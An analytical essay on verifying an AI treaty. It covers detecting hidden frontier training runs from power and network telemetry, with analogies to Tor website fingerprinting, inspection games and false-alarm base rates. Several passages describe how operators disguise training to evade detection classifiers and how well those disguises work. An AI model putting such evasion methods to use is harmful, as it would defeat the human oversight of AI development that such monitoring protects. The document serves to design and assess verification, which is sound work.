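The first premise is the easiest to dispute. A state might insist on examining the meter in its building but let the inspector analyse the readings at home, with a secret classifier that he can change when he likes. However, the raw readings would then have to leave the building, and other governments might dismiss an accusation based on a secret method. Secrecy would also give the inspector limited protection. An input that fools one classifier sometimes fools others, so an operator could build its own classifier and practise against that. The conclusion still seems right for planning even if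 the first premise is too strong, because a test that works against an operator who knows it should also work against one who does not.

The classifier scored 43% to 87% after it had trained on other white-box disguises. Before that training, it had done much worse against some of them. An inspector with a fixed, published test would be in the same position as the classifier before that training. However, Rahman and Tajdari found disguised training easier to recognise when it was spread over several chips, and a forbidden run needs thousands of chips.

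### Secret draws under a public rule

The inspector can publish his method but keep secret when and where he will apply it. Suppose he may make one visit over two months, and the operator sees whether he came in the first month. If the treaty fixed the month of the visit, the operator would cheat in the other one. Instead, the inspector comes in the first month with probability *p* and otherwise in the second. Let the operator's payoff be 1 for a successful violation and −1 for getting caught.

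- If the operator cheats in the first month, its expected gain is (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*.
- If it waits, it can cheat safely in the second month when the visit is already over, so its expected gain is *p*.

When *p* is one third, the operator expects to gain one third whichever option it chooses, even if it knows the odds. It would expect to gain 1 if it knew the month in advance.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2016) solves this problem for any number of periods, inspections and violations. It also shows that the inspector can benefit from moving first, by publicly committing to the odds of inspecting. If detection is bad for both sides, the operator then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. In the example, the operator would comply in the first month and cheat in the second only if the visit had already happened. Avenhaus and Okada extend the idea to tests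 that can raise false alarms, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls such commitments a natural fit for inspection.

The operator must never be able to tell that the inspector has no inspections left. The inspector also needs a random draw that the operator can't predict or influence, and the operator must not learn the result while it can still react. Hash commitments achieve this for stored traffic, but a meter that visibly switches on would reveal the result too early.

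Von Stengel's model also assumes that an inspection always catches a violation in progress. Random timing doesn't help if the disguise passes the test every time. A meter that runs continuously has no timing to keep secret, but the inspector could still choose at random among several agreed tests, and the operator would then need a disguise that passed them all.

### Tests that are expensive to beat

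An inspector can also assume that the operator knows the test and choose one that is costly to evade. Rahman and Tajdari suggest using energy. For the same number of tokens, training needs about three times as much computation as serving, because it also calculates corrections to the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as producing the output. But this helps only if the inspector knows how many tokens the site processed, since a site that uses three times as much energy may just have three times as many customers.

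The rhythm of training may be more useful. When many chips train one model, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector that picks up this rhythm from a meter on a whole facility's electricity supply. They assume that the operator knows how the detector works, its threshold and the meter's specification, but not the random noise in the readings.

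Only one of the eight kinds of disguise tested hid much training from the detector. Its most effective version escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the inspector still caught 87% of such runs over a full day. In a small experiment, this version needed 93% more computation to train a model to the same standard, or 81% more after the settings were tuned for it. But in 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so watching for longer would not have helped. The power readings were also simulated, and the figures for extra computation come from a model with only 30 million weights. A state could spend years looking for a disguise that needs less computation than those eight.

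Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took measurements with a probe on the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. The four disguises they tested reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. That is far less than the hundredfold increase Scher and Thiergart would like, but it would still give the inspector some extra time to find the run in other ways.

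### Revising the test

The inspector can change the test if the operator adapts to it. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, the classifier recognised every disguise it had just trained on after each retraining. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught 48% to 88% of examples of the hardest disguise when it had trained only on the other three, and at least 98% after they added a rule aimed at that disguise.

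These researchers created the disguises themselves, so they knew which recordings contained hidden training. An inspector fooled by an operator would not know this about his own recordings. To get labeled examples, he would need his own team to invent disguises on similar chips, and that team might not think of the one the operator was using.

The inspected state would also have to approve each revision, and could delay it. Once the parties agreed on a new test, the operator could examine it and adapt again. If revisions were annual, a three-month training run could start and finish between two of them. Revision therefore makes it harder to keep using an old disguise, but a well-informed operator still adapts last most of the time.

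### Keeping readings for later methods

By storing readings, an inspector can regain the chance to adapt last. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examines programs that people use to subtly alter their photographs before posting them online, so that a face-recognition system trained on the altered photographs will fail to recognise them elsewhere. One program, Fawkes, was released in July 2020 and had more than 500,000 downloads, but it was ineffective against a system published in March 2021.

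People who alter their photographs to defeat facial recognition cannot change a photograph that a company has already copied, so the alteration has to work against every system that anyone builds later. The company can keep the photographs and wait for better software without knowing how the alteration works. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that people have the advantage when they disguise their faces in front of a system that is already fixed. A data center operator facing an agreed test has the same advantage, but loses it if the inspector keeps the readings and may later apply new methods to them.

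The storage needed depends on the instrument. A facility meter that takes 20 readings a second, at four bytes each, produces about 2.5 gigabytes a year. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took 10 million readings a second, which at two bytes each is about 1.7 terabytes a day for one chip. Their classifier worked nearly as well with one reading in 256, but storing even that fraction for 100,000 chips would take about 250 petabytes a year.

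A later method can use only what the instrument recorded. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the detector found nearly all undisguised training when it had two readings a second but only 33% when it had one. Negotiators would have to choose the level of detail before anyone knew how much future methods would need. Even a very detailed record would be useless if a disguise made training produce the same readings as permitted work.

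More detailed readings also increase the risk to honest operators. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical measurements, and future methods may recover more. An operator might therefore insist that the archive stay in its building under joint control and that both sides approve each new analysis. The operator would then learn about each new method before it was used, but too late to change the old readings. Each new analysis would also add another chance of a false alarm from an honest operator's records.

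Re-examination cannot undo a training run. By the time a better method exposes the run, the state may have used the model for years and copied it to other sites. The threat of later discovery can still deter a state that expects the treaty to last and would suffer if exposed. It is much less likely to deter one that plans to leave the treaty as soon as the model is ready.

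## What laboratory accuracy says about real use

Most accuracy figures for website fingerprinting come from tests in which the researchers recorded the training and test examples on the same machines, at about the same time, with only one page open. In 2014, Juarez and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time and measured the effect on a classifier for 100 popular pages.

| Difference between training and test | Accuracy without the difference | Accuracy with it |
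|---|---|---|
| A second page loading in another tab | 77% | 8–10% |
| Trained in Leuven, tested in New York | 67% | 9% |
| Trained in Singapore, tested in New York | 76% | 69% |
| Minor browser update | 76% | 72% |
| Major browser update | 63% | 30% |

Accuracy also fell below 50% less than ten days after the examples were collected, because pages change. Google's German home page, for instance, produced noticeably larger traces when it carried a special drawing for Valentine's Day.

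Examples from Singapore worked well in New York, so distance alone does not explain the drop between Leuven and New York. The Leuven machine was on a university network, while the other two were in one company's data centers. Juarez and colleagues think the classifier did better between those two because their connections were similar.

### What an eavesdropper can repair

Wang and Goldberg (2016), in *On Realistically Attacking Tor with Website Fingerprinting*, replied that an eavesdropper needs few examples and can easily keep them up to date. They used 31 loads of each of 100 monitored pages (the pages the eavesdropper wants to detect) and 3,700 loads of other pages. Their classifier found 77% of visits to monitored pages and wrongly flagged 0.3% of other visits. At about 12 seconds per load, one machine can collect all 6,800 examples again in 0.9 days.

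They also measured how the age of the examples affected accuracy. With examples one to three days old, the classifier still found 77% of the visits and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. After two weeks without updates, it found 62% and wrongly flagged 3.5%.

Browsing in a second tab was a harder problem. If a user pauses for at least a second between pages, the eavesdropper can split the recording at the pause with almost no loss of accuracy. But when two pages loaded at once, Wang and Goldberg found the start of the second only about a third of the time. They also failed to remove the traffic of a music stream or a large download from a recording. Adding the same background traffic to the training examples worked better. The classifier then found 69% of monitored visits made while music was streaming and 48% of those made during a download.

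Wang and Goldberg acknowledged that they did not know how accurate the attack would be in practice, because that depends on how people browse.

### Tests on genuine traffic

Whoever runs a Tor exit relay can label real users' traces with the site they visit, but not with the page they open. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, used such labels to train and test a classifier on 3.9 million genuine traces from one week. The classifier was over 95% accurate when monitoring five popular sites, but its accuracy stayed below 80% with 25 sites and below 60% with 100.

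Averages like these can hide poor results on most sites. On a list that mixed more and less popular sites, the classifier missed over three quarters of the visits to 262 of the 307 sites. Overall accuracy was still about 60%, largely because the classifier almost always recognised one very common site. Cherubin and colleagues suspect that this traffic came from Tor Browser checking for updates.

They also compared training on genuine page loads with training on page loads made by a script. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises what share of the observer's alarms are correct as he makes the classifier more or less cautious. On the five sites where the classifiers did best, genuine examples gave 0.52 and scripted ones 0.03. But the script loaded a fixed list of pages ten times each, while people could open any page on those sites. The low score may be due as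 much to the choice of pages as to any difference between scripts and people.

Cherubin and colleagues kept no traces, to protect users, so nobody can repeat their analysis. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) addressed this in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* with GTT23, a dataset of 13.9 million genuine traces from 13 weeks of 2023. They also surveyed 28 earlier datasets, which contained only web traffic, mostly visits to popular pages. In GTT23, by contrast, the median trace had 25 cells, or about 10 kilobytes, far too little for a typical web page, and about 80% of the 1.1 million sites appeared only once.

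An eavesdropper has to recognise traffic near the user, where delays give cells a different order and timing from those in exit recordings. Jansen's *CELLSHIFT* cites earlier work that put the resulting loss of accuracy at 17% in the median case and 93% in the worst. To reduce the mismatch, Jansen estimates the round-trip delay from each recording and corrects the timestamps. If a round trip between user and exit takes 0.6 seconds, each of its six steps takes about 0.1 seconds. A cell that leaves the exit for the user at 5.0 seconds therefore passes the entry relay, two steps away, at about 5.2 seconds, and a cell from the user that reaches the exit at 5.0 seconds passed the entry relay at about 4.8 seconds.

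Jansen used this method to make many versions of each training example with different delays. On genuine traces, classifiers trained this way were 5 to 25 percentage points more accurate in a closed world than those trained with the best existing methods. However, nobody can label genuine traffic at the entry, so the test traces were also exit recordings with corrected timestamps. Some of the gain may come from using similar corrections in training and testing.

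### What the disagreement turns on

The most favourable recent result for the eavesdropper comes from Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*. They ran a guard relay, recorded genuine traffic there without trying to identify it, and mixed the recordings with scripted visits to 103 monitored pages. With training visits from Australia and test visits from Canada, the Deep Fingerprinting network found 92% of monitored visits (its recall), and about 96% of its alarms were correct (its precision).

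These figures apply when one visit in eleven is to a monitored page, a base rate of 9%. If such visits were rarer, the chance that an alarm is correct (the Bayesian detection rate) would be lower.

Other classifiers that did equally well in the laboratory failed when the location changed. The table gives the recall of three.

| Classifier | Laboratory dataset | Trained in Australia, tested in Canada | Trained and tested in both | Six months after training, in Britain |
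|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 94% | 92% | 97% | 58% |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 96% | 3% | 97% | 67% |
| Holmes | 93% | 0.4% | 96% | 56% |

Deep Fingerprinting uses only the direction of cells. The other two classifiers rely heavily on timing, which varies with location. A round trip to the relay took 223 milliseconds from Australia but 68 from Canada. Yet Robust Fingerprinting, one of the two that use timing, held up best over six months, so a classifier that works well from a new location may not be the one that stays accurate longest.

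Shadbeh and colleagues give three possible reasons why they succeeded where Cherubin and colleagues had trouble. They trained and tested on traffic recorded at the same point in the network, they labelled individual pages instead of whole sites, and they had at least 200 visits per page from each location, whereas some sites in the earlier study had as few as ten. They doubt that the recording point was the main reason, because another study corrected for that difference and still got poor results.

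Another difference is that real people made the visits the classifier had to recognise in the main experiment by Cherubin and colleagues, whereas scripts made them in the 2026 study, in both training and testing. Only the background traffic in the 2026 study was genuine. Its result is good evidence that genuine background traffic does not conceal a specific page that loads cleanly, but it doesn't show how often the classifier would recognise a visit by a person who interrupts the page load or opens a different page on the same site.

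Shadbeh and colleagues argue that scripted visits should differ little from visits by people, because Tor Browser standardises its settings and deletes cookies when it closes. That seems reasonable for a static page such as a guide for protesters, but less so for a site whose content changes with every visit. As a next step, they propose a test on real, well-labelled visits to monitored pages. Until somebody runs it, both findings can be right, since recognising an exact page is easier than recognising everything people do on a site.

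The 2026 figures also predate Conflux, a change to Tor that splits a page's traffic between two paths. An eavesdropper on the user's own line can still observe both paths, but a guard relay usually carries only one, and Deep Fingerprinting's recall fell to 29% in the same Australia-to-Canada test.

### Examples from the inspected machines

Juarez and colleagues distinguish a targeted observer, who copies one victim's settings, from one who applies the same classifier to everybody. They thought mass surveillance was infeasible with the attacks of 2014 but that a targeted observer might do better. An inspector is a targeted observer with an unusual advantage, because under Scher and Thiergart's proposal he gets labelled runs on the machines he will later monitor.

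Each laboratory assumption has a counterpart in a data center.

| Assumption on the web | Counterpart in inspection | What the inspector can do |
|---|---|---|
| The examples are recent | Models, software and chips have not changed | Require notice of changes, with new examples |
| Training and test use the same kind of connection | The chips and wiring are the same | Record examples on the inspected machines |
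| The browser version is the same | The training and serving software is the same | Require the operator to declare versions |
| Only one page loads at a time | Each meter covers one job | Meter groups of chips separately |
| The user visits only listed pages | The operator declares every job | Query any job that is not on the list |
| Scripted visits resemble real ones | Demonstrations resemble daily work | Compare demonstrations with ordinary days |

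Whether the one-job assumption holds depends on where the meters are. A single meter for a whole building records many jobs together. Attempts to remove music from web traces failed, which suggests that an inspector should not count on separating the jobs afterwards. Meters on separate groups of chips would avoid the problem if each group runs one job at a time.

Training examples take longer to collect in a data center than on the web. Shadbeh and colleagues found that 70 training visits per page were enough to recognise 90% of monitored visits while wrongly flagging 0.5% of others. An inspector who wanted 70 one-hour recordings for each of 20 permitted workloads would need 1,400 hours of recording, or 14 hours on each of 100 groups of chips. That seems feasible, but the recordings would have to come from many separate runs with different settings, because 70 hours from a single job would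 share the same model, settings and chips and would not be 70 independent examples.

The inspector would also want examples from several sites. Robust Fingerprinting's recall rose from 3% to 97% once its training included both locations, though this does not show how it would perform at a third. If he had examples only from his own country, he could try to correct them for the differences, as Jansen does for delay, but correcting for different chips, software and models would probably be much harder.

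Drift is easier to manage in AI data centers than on the web, because a treaty can require the operator to announce changes. If the operator must supply new examples before it introduces a new model or chip, its work is delayed, but if it may update first, the inspector has to use an outdated classifier until the examples arrive.

### Staged violations and staged normality

No agreement is in force, so no inspector has recorded a hidden frontier training run, and the only examples of violations are staged. Recordings of ordinary training contain no attempts to hide it, and the disguises in Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry study are ones that researchers could devise on a small scale. A state's hidden run might be thousands of times larger and use methods invented after the inspector built the classifier.

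The inspector's side could stage violations on its own chips without showing the operator which disguises it has thought of, but its hardware would again differ from the operator's. Staging them on the operator's machines would remove this mismatch but reveal the disguises. A staged run need not produce a dangerous model, because training on meaningless data creates gradients of the same size and so should produce much the same traffic.

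Examples of permitted work raise a different problem because the operator under suspicion stages them. In web research, the scripts misled classifiers even though nobody meant them to. An operator that plans to cheat has a reason to make its permitted work look as varied as possible. Suppose its serving machines normally exchange 1 to 2 megabytes per second but reach 20 in the demonstrations. An inspector who sets an alarm just above 20 will miss a forbidden run that exchanges 15.

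An honest operator would also want to demonstrate its most unusual work, to avoid a false accusation later, so a wide range does not prove bad faith. The inspector can compare the range with readings from ordinary days. If readings near 20 never recur in months of operation, he has grounds to ask for a lower limit.

Recomputation could also supply training examples that nobody staged. When the inspector picks a past job at random and confirms what it was, the meter readings from that job become a labelled example, which the operator did not know the inspector would use when the job ran. On the web, Cherubin and colleagues found that a classifier trained first on scripted examples and then on genuine ones reached the same average precision, 0.52, as one trained only on genuine examples. An inspector might likewise start with demonstrations and replace them as confirmed jobs accumulate. This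 would give him many examples of permitted work but still none of a hidden violation.

### Checking a declaration instead of looking for a violation

An inspector who has examples only of permitted work can ask whether the readings match what the operator declared, instead of whether they look like forbidden training. The two tests need different information. Let *P* and *Q* again be the distributions for permitted and forbidden work, and *x* a set of readings. To recognise a violation, the inspector raises an alarm when

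*Q*(*x*) / *P*(*x*) > *t*,

where *t* is a threshold he chooses. He cannot calculate this without knowing *Q*, and his only information about *Q* comes from staged examples. To check a declaration, he works out the distribution *P*ⱼ for the declared job *j* and asks for an explanation when

*P*ⱼ(*x*) < *c*,

where *c* is a limit for how unlikely a reading may be. This test does not use *Q* at all.

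Comparing traffic with the operator's declaration can also reveal discrepancies that a classifier would miss. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip node serving text at full load needs about 1.4 megabytes per second. If the operator declares half that load, the inspector should see about 0.7. A reading of 1.4 would contradict the declaration, but a classifier trained to tell serving from training would label it as ordinary serving.

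An eavesdropper can't use this approach because he has no declaration and most of the traffic he sees is unfamiliar. Juarez and colleagues tested a classifier trained on 100 popular sites against pages that real people had visited. For one person, it made 56 correct guesses and 344 wrong ones, since it had to pick one of its 100 sites every time. When it could answer "unknown" if it was unsure, the wrong guesses fell to 32 and the correct ones to about 27. An eavesdropper usually can't follow up on an "unknown" because so many sites appear only once. In a building where every job is supposed to be on a list, an inspector who gets an "unknown" can ask for the records.

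The two tests also degrade differently. Over six months, Deep Fingerprinting's recall fell from 95% to 58% while its precision fell only from 98% to 84%, so the main change was that it missed more of its targets. A test of declarations would tend to raise more false alarms instead, because honest work stops matching the old examples after an update. False alarms are a nuisance, but the operator will complain about them and supply new examples, whereas nobody will report a missed violation.

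An inspector checking declarations can use honest records to set *c* so that, say, one honest reading in a thousand falls outside the limit, but he cannot use them to work out how many violations would fall inside it. Staged violations are useful for testing the method, even if they are too unlike real ones to train a classifier. A forbidden job that produces the same readings as the declared one will still pass.

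The approach works least well for research, where engineers often run jobs that nobody has run before. The inspector has no examples of these jobs to work out *P*ⱼ from, and a very generous limit would let almost anything pass as an experiment. He could require the operator to keep such work on a small, declared set of chips, and he could recompute a larger share of it.

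## False alarms, missed violations and base rates

A classifier can label 97% of cases correctly and still raise alarms that are almost always false, if the activity it looks for is rare enough. Someone who receives an alarm needs to know the chance that it is real, which Juarez and colleagues call the Bayesian detection rate. This rate depends on the base rate *b*, the recall *r* (the share of real cases that the classifier flags) and the false-positive rate *f* (the share of all other cases that it flags).

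Among *N* cases, *bN* are real, and the classifier flags *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are innocent, and it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. The chance that a flag is real is therefore

*rb* / [*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)].

In a 2014 test, the observer monitored the home pages of Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter. The classifier found 80% of visits to these pages and wrongly flagged 2.6% of visits to other pages. If people opened each of 30,000 pages once, including these four, the classifier would on average flag 3.2 visits to the monitored pages and about 780 visits to the other 29,996, so only about 0.4% of its flags would be right.

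People do not visit all pages equally often, so Juarez and colleagues also took base rates from the browsing records of paid volunteers. The four home pages made up about 3.5% of visits, which raises the figure to 53%. For four less popular pages, with a base rate of 0.5%, the formula gives 13%. (The paper has 0.13%, apparently a slip.) Juarez and colleagues expect the pages that a government would want to monitor, such as an entry on a whistleblower's blog, to be rarer still.

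In the Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks*, Mike Perry considered a classifier that detects 60% of visits to censored pages and wrongly flags 0.5% of other visits. If one visit in 1,000 is to a censored page, about nine in ten of its flags are false. Perry also calculated that even with a false-positive rate of 0.2%, 18% of users would be wrongly flagged at least once after 100 page loads, and 86.5% after 1,000.

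The false-positive rate an observer needs depends on how rare the target is, because half of all flags are right when *f* is roughly equal to *rb*. Perry thought false positives would ruin the attack unless their rate was far below one in a million, but the formula does not support a fixed limit. False positives are still a problem for the best classifiers of 2026. The precision and recall that Shadbeh and colleagues measured for one classifier at a 9% base rate imply a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. If one visit in 1,000 were to a monitored page, only about 18% of that classifier's flags would be right.

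### How often an inspector's flag would be right

Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier illustrates the same problem in a data center. It had a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. About 97% of its flags were right, but 867 of the 1,404 runs in the dataset were training. Forbidden training should be much rarer at a site that is supposed only to serve models. The table shows how often a flag would be right at different base rates. In the second-to-last column, the false-positive rate is cut to a tenth. In the last column, recall is instead lowered to 43%, the worst result against unfamiliar disguises.

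| Share of windows with forbidden training | Classifier as measured | A tenth of the false positives | Recall of 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.7% | 93% |
| 10% | 78% | 97% | 61% |
| 1% | 25% | 77% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 24% | 1.4% |

Suppose the inspector checks 1,000 groups of chips every hour, or 24,000 a day. He would get about 730 false flags a day even if the operator never cheated. If each flag took one person half an hour to resolve, the inspector would need about 46 people working eight-hour days.

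An inspector could reduce the number of false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases. The classifier gives a probability that a window contains training, so its users can choose the threshold for flagging one. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for hidden training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company, which would not want to trouble its customers.

The false-positive rate at a real site could also be much lower than 3.06%. Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy on undisguised workloads when the classifier's training data included examples from the same model of chip. But a perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that errors are very rare. Their dataset has 537 runs of workloads other than training. Even if the classifier had flagged none of them, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.56%. At that rate, with a base rate of 0.1%, only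 about 15% of flags would be correct.

### Errors that repeat

An inspector can watch the same chips for months, and several flags are stronger evidence than one. If errors in different windows are independent, each flag multiplies the odds of a violation by *r*/*f*, which is about 32 for this classifier. If one group in 1,000 is training, a group flagged once has a 3% chance of being that group. The chance rises to 51% after two flags and 97% after three.

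Tao Wang, whose own attack Perry had criticised, made a similar argument in the comments below the Tor Project post. Suppose a government wants to know which of 1,000 people published a blog post at a known time. A classifier with 95% recall and a 0.2% false-positive rate would probably flag the writer and about two others. If the writer published again, a second flag on the same person would raise the chance that they were the writer from about 32% to over 99%.

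Perry conceded that knowing the time and having a short list of suspects helps, but thought this a narrow case. In general, he argued, repeated flags may show only that somebody often visits a page that looks like the target, because the classifier will mistake that page for the target every time. His objection is stronger when the observer has only the flags than in Wang's example, where an innocent person would have to load the look-alike page at both of the times when a post appeared.

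Data centers are closer to the second situation, because the same workload may run on the same chips for weeks. If the errors behind the 730 false flags a day are independent, each lawful group gets about three false flags every four days on average, while a group that is training gets nearly 24 flags a day. The inspector can tell them apart within a day. But the same total could come from about 31 groups whose unusual lawful work triggers a flag every hour, while the other lawful groups never trigger one. Even after three months, the inspector would be no better at telling the training group from those 31 than on the first day.

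Missed violations can also be spread across all runs or concentrated in certain disguises. A miss rate of 1.1% might mean that the classifier misses about one window in 90 of every forbidden run, which hardly matters over three months. Or the classifier might miss one disguise in 90 every time and always catch the others. An operator that knows the test will look for the disguise that always works and use it for the whole run.

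An overall accuracy figure does not distinguish these cases. Perry criticised several fingerprinting papers for not reporting which pages their classifiers repeatedly got wrong. An inspector would similarly need error rates for each workload and each disguise.

Repeated false alarms are easier to deal with than repeated misses. The operator can explain an unusual workload once, and the inspector can add it to his list of known jobs, so he has to resolve 31 cases instead of 730 a day. However, a forbidden job that resembles the cleared workload would then also pass, so the inspector should check that workload from time to time.

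### Closer inspection after a flag

An eavesdropper who doubts a flag can only look at the same recording again. Juarez and colleagues tried this by rejecting the classifier's low-confidence flags, which removed over 63% of the false positives. Even if this had removed no correct flags, it would have raised the Bayesian detection rate in the example with 30,000 pages from 0.4% to only about 1.1%. They concluded that the problem remained open.

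An inspector can ask for new evidence, such as the records behind a flagged window, and recompute the work. Suppose, for illustration, that recomputation detects 90% of the violations it examines and wrongly fails one lawful window in 1,000, and that its errors are independent of the classifier's. At a base rate of 0.1%, real violations then make up 97% of the windows that fail both checks, and false flags fall from 730 a day to fewer than one. The share of violations caught also falls, from 98.9% to 89%, because a violation now has to fail both checks.

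This would take little computation. If each check covers 30 seconds, the window length in Rahman and Tajdari's main test, checking 730 flagged windows would take one group of chips about six hours, plus the time to load the models. Most flags would then need no human attention.

Following up flags won't catch disguised training that the classifier never flags. The inspector should therefore also recompute randomly chosen windows, flagged or not. If one group in 1,000 is training without a break, 100 random checks a day have about a 59% chance of exposing it within ten days and over a 99.9% chance within 90. The calculation again assumes that each check has an independent 90% chance of succeeding.

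A treaty might limit the number of follow-ups, since each one could reveal more of the operator's secrets. False alarms would then use up some of the allowed follow-ups, so a cheating operator would have a reason to welcome false alarms, and perhaps to provoke more by running unusual but lawful work.

### When the operator chooses the base rate

The examples so far treat the base rate as fixed, which is roughly right for web users who do not know that anybody is watching. Some would change their behaviour if they knew. Wang, for example, expected dissidents to censor themselves if they learned that the government could probably see what they posted over Tor.

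An operator under a treaty knows about the inspector and can weigh its chances of being caught before deciding whether to cheat. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore treat inspection as a statistical test extended into a game between the inspector and the operator.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) introduces the idea with ticket inspectors in Munich. Suppose a fare is €3 and the fine is €60. If inspectors check 5% of passengers, somebody who never buys a ticket can expect to pay 5% of €60, or €3 a trip, which is the same as the fare. If inspectors check more than 5%, buying a ticket is cheaper. If they checked everybody, everybody would buy a ticket and there would be no fines to collect. A very effective system would therefore bring in little money from fines, so the city treasurer's complaint that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors did not show that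 the system was failing.

Avenhaus's arms-control game works in the same way, except that checks can give wrong results. The operator gains *g* from an undetected violation, loses *s* if it is caught, and loses *h* from a false alarm. The inspector checks with probability *p*. A check detects a violation with probability *r* and raises a false alarm with probability *f*.

- If the operator complies, its expected payoff is −*pfh*.
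- If it violates, the inspector catches it with probability *pr*, so its expected payoff is (1 − *pr*)*g* − *prs*, which equals *g* − *pr*(*g* + *s*).

Compliance is at least as good for the operator when −*pfh* ≥ *g* − *pr*(*g* + *s*). Solving for *p* gives the inspection frequency that deters:

*p* ≥ *g* / [*r*(*g* + *s*) − *fh*].

The next table applies this to the classifier's error rates, using the invented assumption that a false alarm harms the operator half as much as a successful violation would benefit it.

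| Chance that a check detects a violation | Getting caught costs as much as success gains | Getting caught costs four times as much | Getting caught costs nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 51% | 20% | 10% |
| 87% | 58% | 23% | 12% |
| 43% | No frequency is enough | 47% | 23% |

A severe penalty can thus make up for a mediocre test. But the inspector has to guess how much the other state wants the model and how much it fears exposure, and a wrong guess could make the calculation useless. The operator must also believe that the inspector will check as often as he claims.

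Suppose instead that the inspector has made no commitment and checks only when he expects to gain by it. Let a false alarm cost him *w*, and let catching a violation that he would otherwise have missed be worth *v*. Checking pays if *brv* is greater than (1 − *b*)*fw*. If violations are more common than that, he always checks and the operator has reason to stop. If they are rarer, he does not check and the operator has reason to start again. In equilibrium the two sides are equal, and putting that condition into the formula for the Bayesian detection rate gives

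chance that a flag is real = *w* / (*w* + *v*).

If the inspector values catching a violation 19 times as much as avoiding a false alarm, 5% of flags are real, however accurate the classifier is. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the operator would violate about 0.16% of the time. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value would reduce violations to about 0.016% of the time, but 5% of flags would still be real.

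If the inspector commits to checking often enough, the operator complies and every flag is false. The Bayesian detection rate, which is the share of flags that are real violations, is then zero even though the inspection has done what the parties wanted. A low rate is therefore a serious flaw in an eavesdropper's classifier, but on its own it is weak evidence about whether a treaty is working.

Avenhaus also considers an inspector who always checks and announces his false-alarm rate in advance. His best choice is the lowest rate that still deters violations. If the operator's loss from being caught is four times its gain from an undetected violation, a test that detects only about one violation in five is enough to deter it. The inspector could then set a very strict threshold for raising an alarm, which would spare honest operators most of the false alarms. If the loss and the gain were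 equal, he would have to detect about half of violations.

### What each error costs

On the web, the harm from a false alarm depends on what the eavesdropper does with it. If he blocks the page, it fails to load for an innocent user, and Wang considered a 0.2% rate of these errors tolerable for a censor. If he arrests the user, the harm is far greater, but it falls on the user rather than the eavesdropper. A government that cares little about punishing innocent people might act on flags that are usually wrong. A missed visit matters little to the government if the person is likely to return to the same site.

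In arms control, a false alarm hurts the inspector as well as the inspected state. Avenhaus's model assigns both sides a loss from a false alarm, and *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on verification theory, says that avoiding false alarms is clearly in both players' interest. It also notes that inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of cases, so most alarms will concern states that have done nothing wrong. After hundreds of false alarms, other governments may dismiss a real one.

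A missed violation can be much worse in a treaty than on the web, because a single training run may be all a cheating state needs. In another of Avenhaus's models, the inspector's loss grows with the time between the violation and its detection. A classifier that misses only the first few hours of a run does little harm, but one that first detects the run in its last week may be too late.

An inspector can weigh the two errors separately for each step he might take. He should take a step if the chance of a violation exceeds

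cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly holding back).

Suppose that ignoring a real violation does 1,000 units of harm, needlessly asking for records does 1 and needlessly searching the site does 50. An inspector should then ask for records if the chance of a violation is above 0.1% and search the site if it is above about 5%. A single flag with a 3% chance of being right therefore justifies asking for records but not searching the site. If a false public accusation did as much harm as a missed violation, the inspector would need a chance above 50% before making one.

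These calculations assume that the inspector wants to avoid false alarms. An inspector from a rival state might not mind them, because each one gives him a reason to demand more of the operator's records. The operator could reasonably insist that each flag first go through an automatic check in the sealed room, and that people see the data only if the check doesn't clear the flag.

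## Threat models that fit inspection better

The website-fingerprinting model does not account for an operator who fears that the inspector will misuse his access. An older model, the prisoners and the warden, arose from that fear among designers of arms-control sensors. In another model, from research on internet censorship, people disguise forbidden traffic as a permitted kind. How well either model fits a data center depends partly on who controls the two ends of a link, whether the observer may intervene, whether the hider has to imitate something permitted, and who can trust the measurement.

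### The prisoners and the warden

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, posed the prisoners' problem in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden will carry their letters if he can read them, partly because he hopes to fool them with a forged one. The prisoners expect forgeries, so they add to each letter a code that proves who wrote it. To plan the escape, they have to hide a second message in letters that the warden will read and approve.

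The hidden route is called a subliminal channel. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains it with an example that hides a single bit.

1. Each message has 48 bits, followed by 16 zeros that show it is genuine. The sender encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. The warden has a different key, which can only decrypt.
2. Of the 2^64 possible encrypted messages, only 2^48 decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros. A forger who guesses therefore succeeds once in 65,536 attempts.
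3. Unknown to the warden, the sender has two secret keys. Messages encrypted with either one decrypt to the same text. The sender uses one key to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1.
4. The warden decrypts the message and finds exactly what he expected. The receiver encrypts the text again with both keys and sees which one the sender used.

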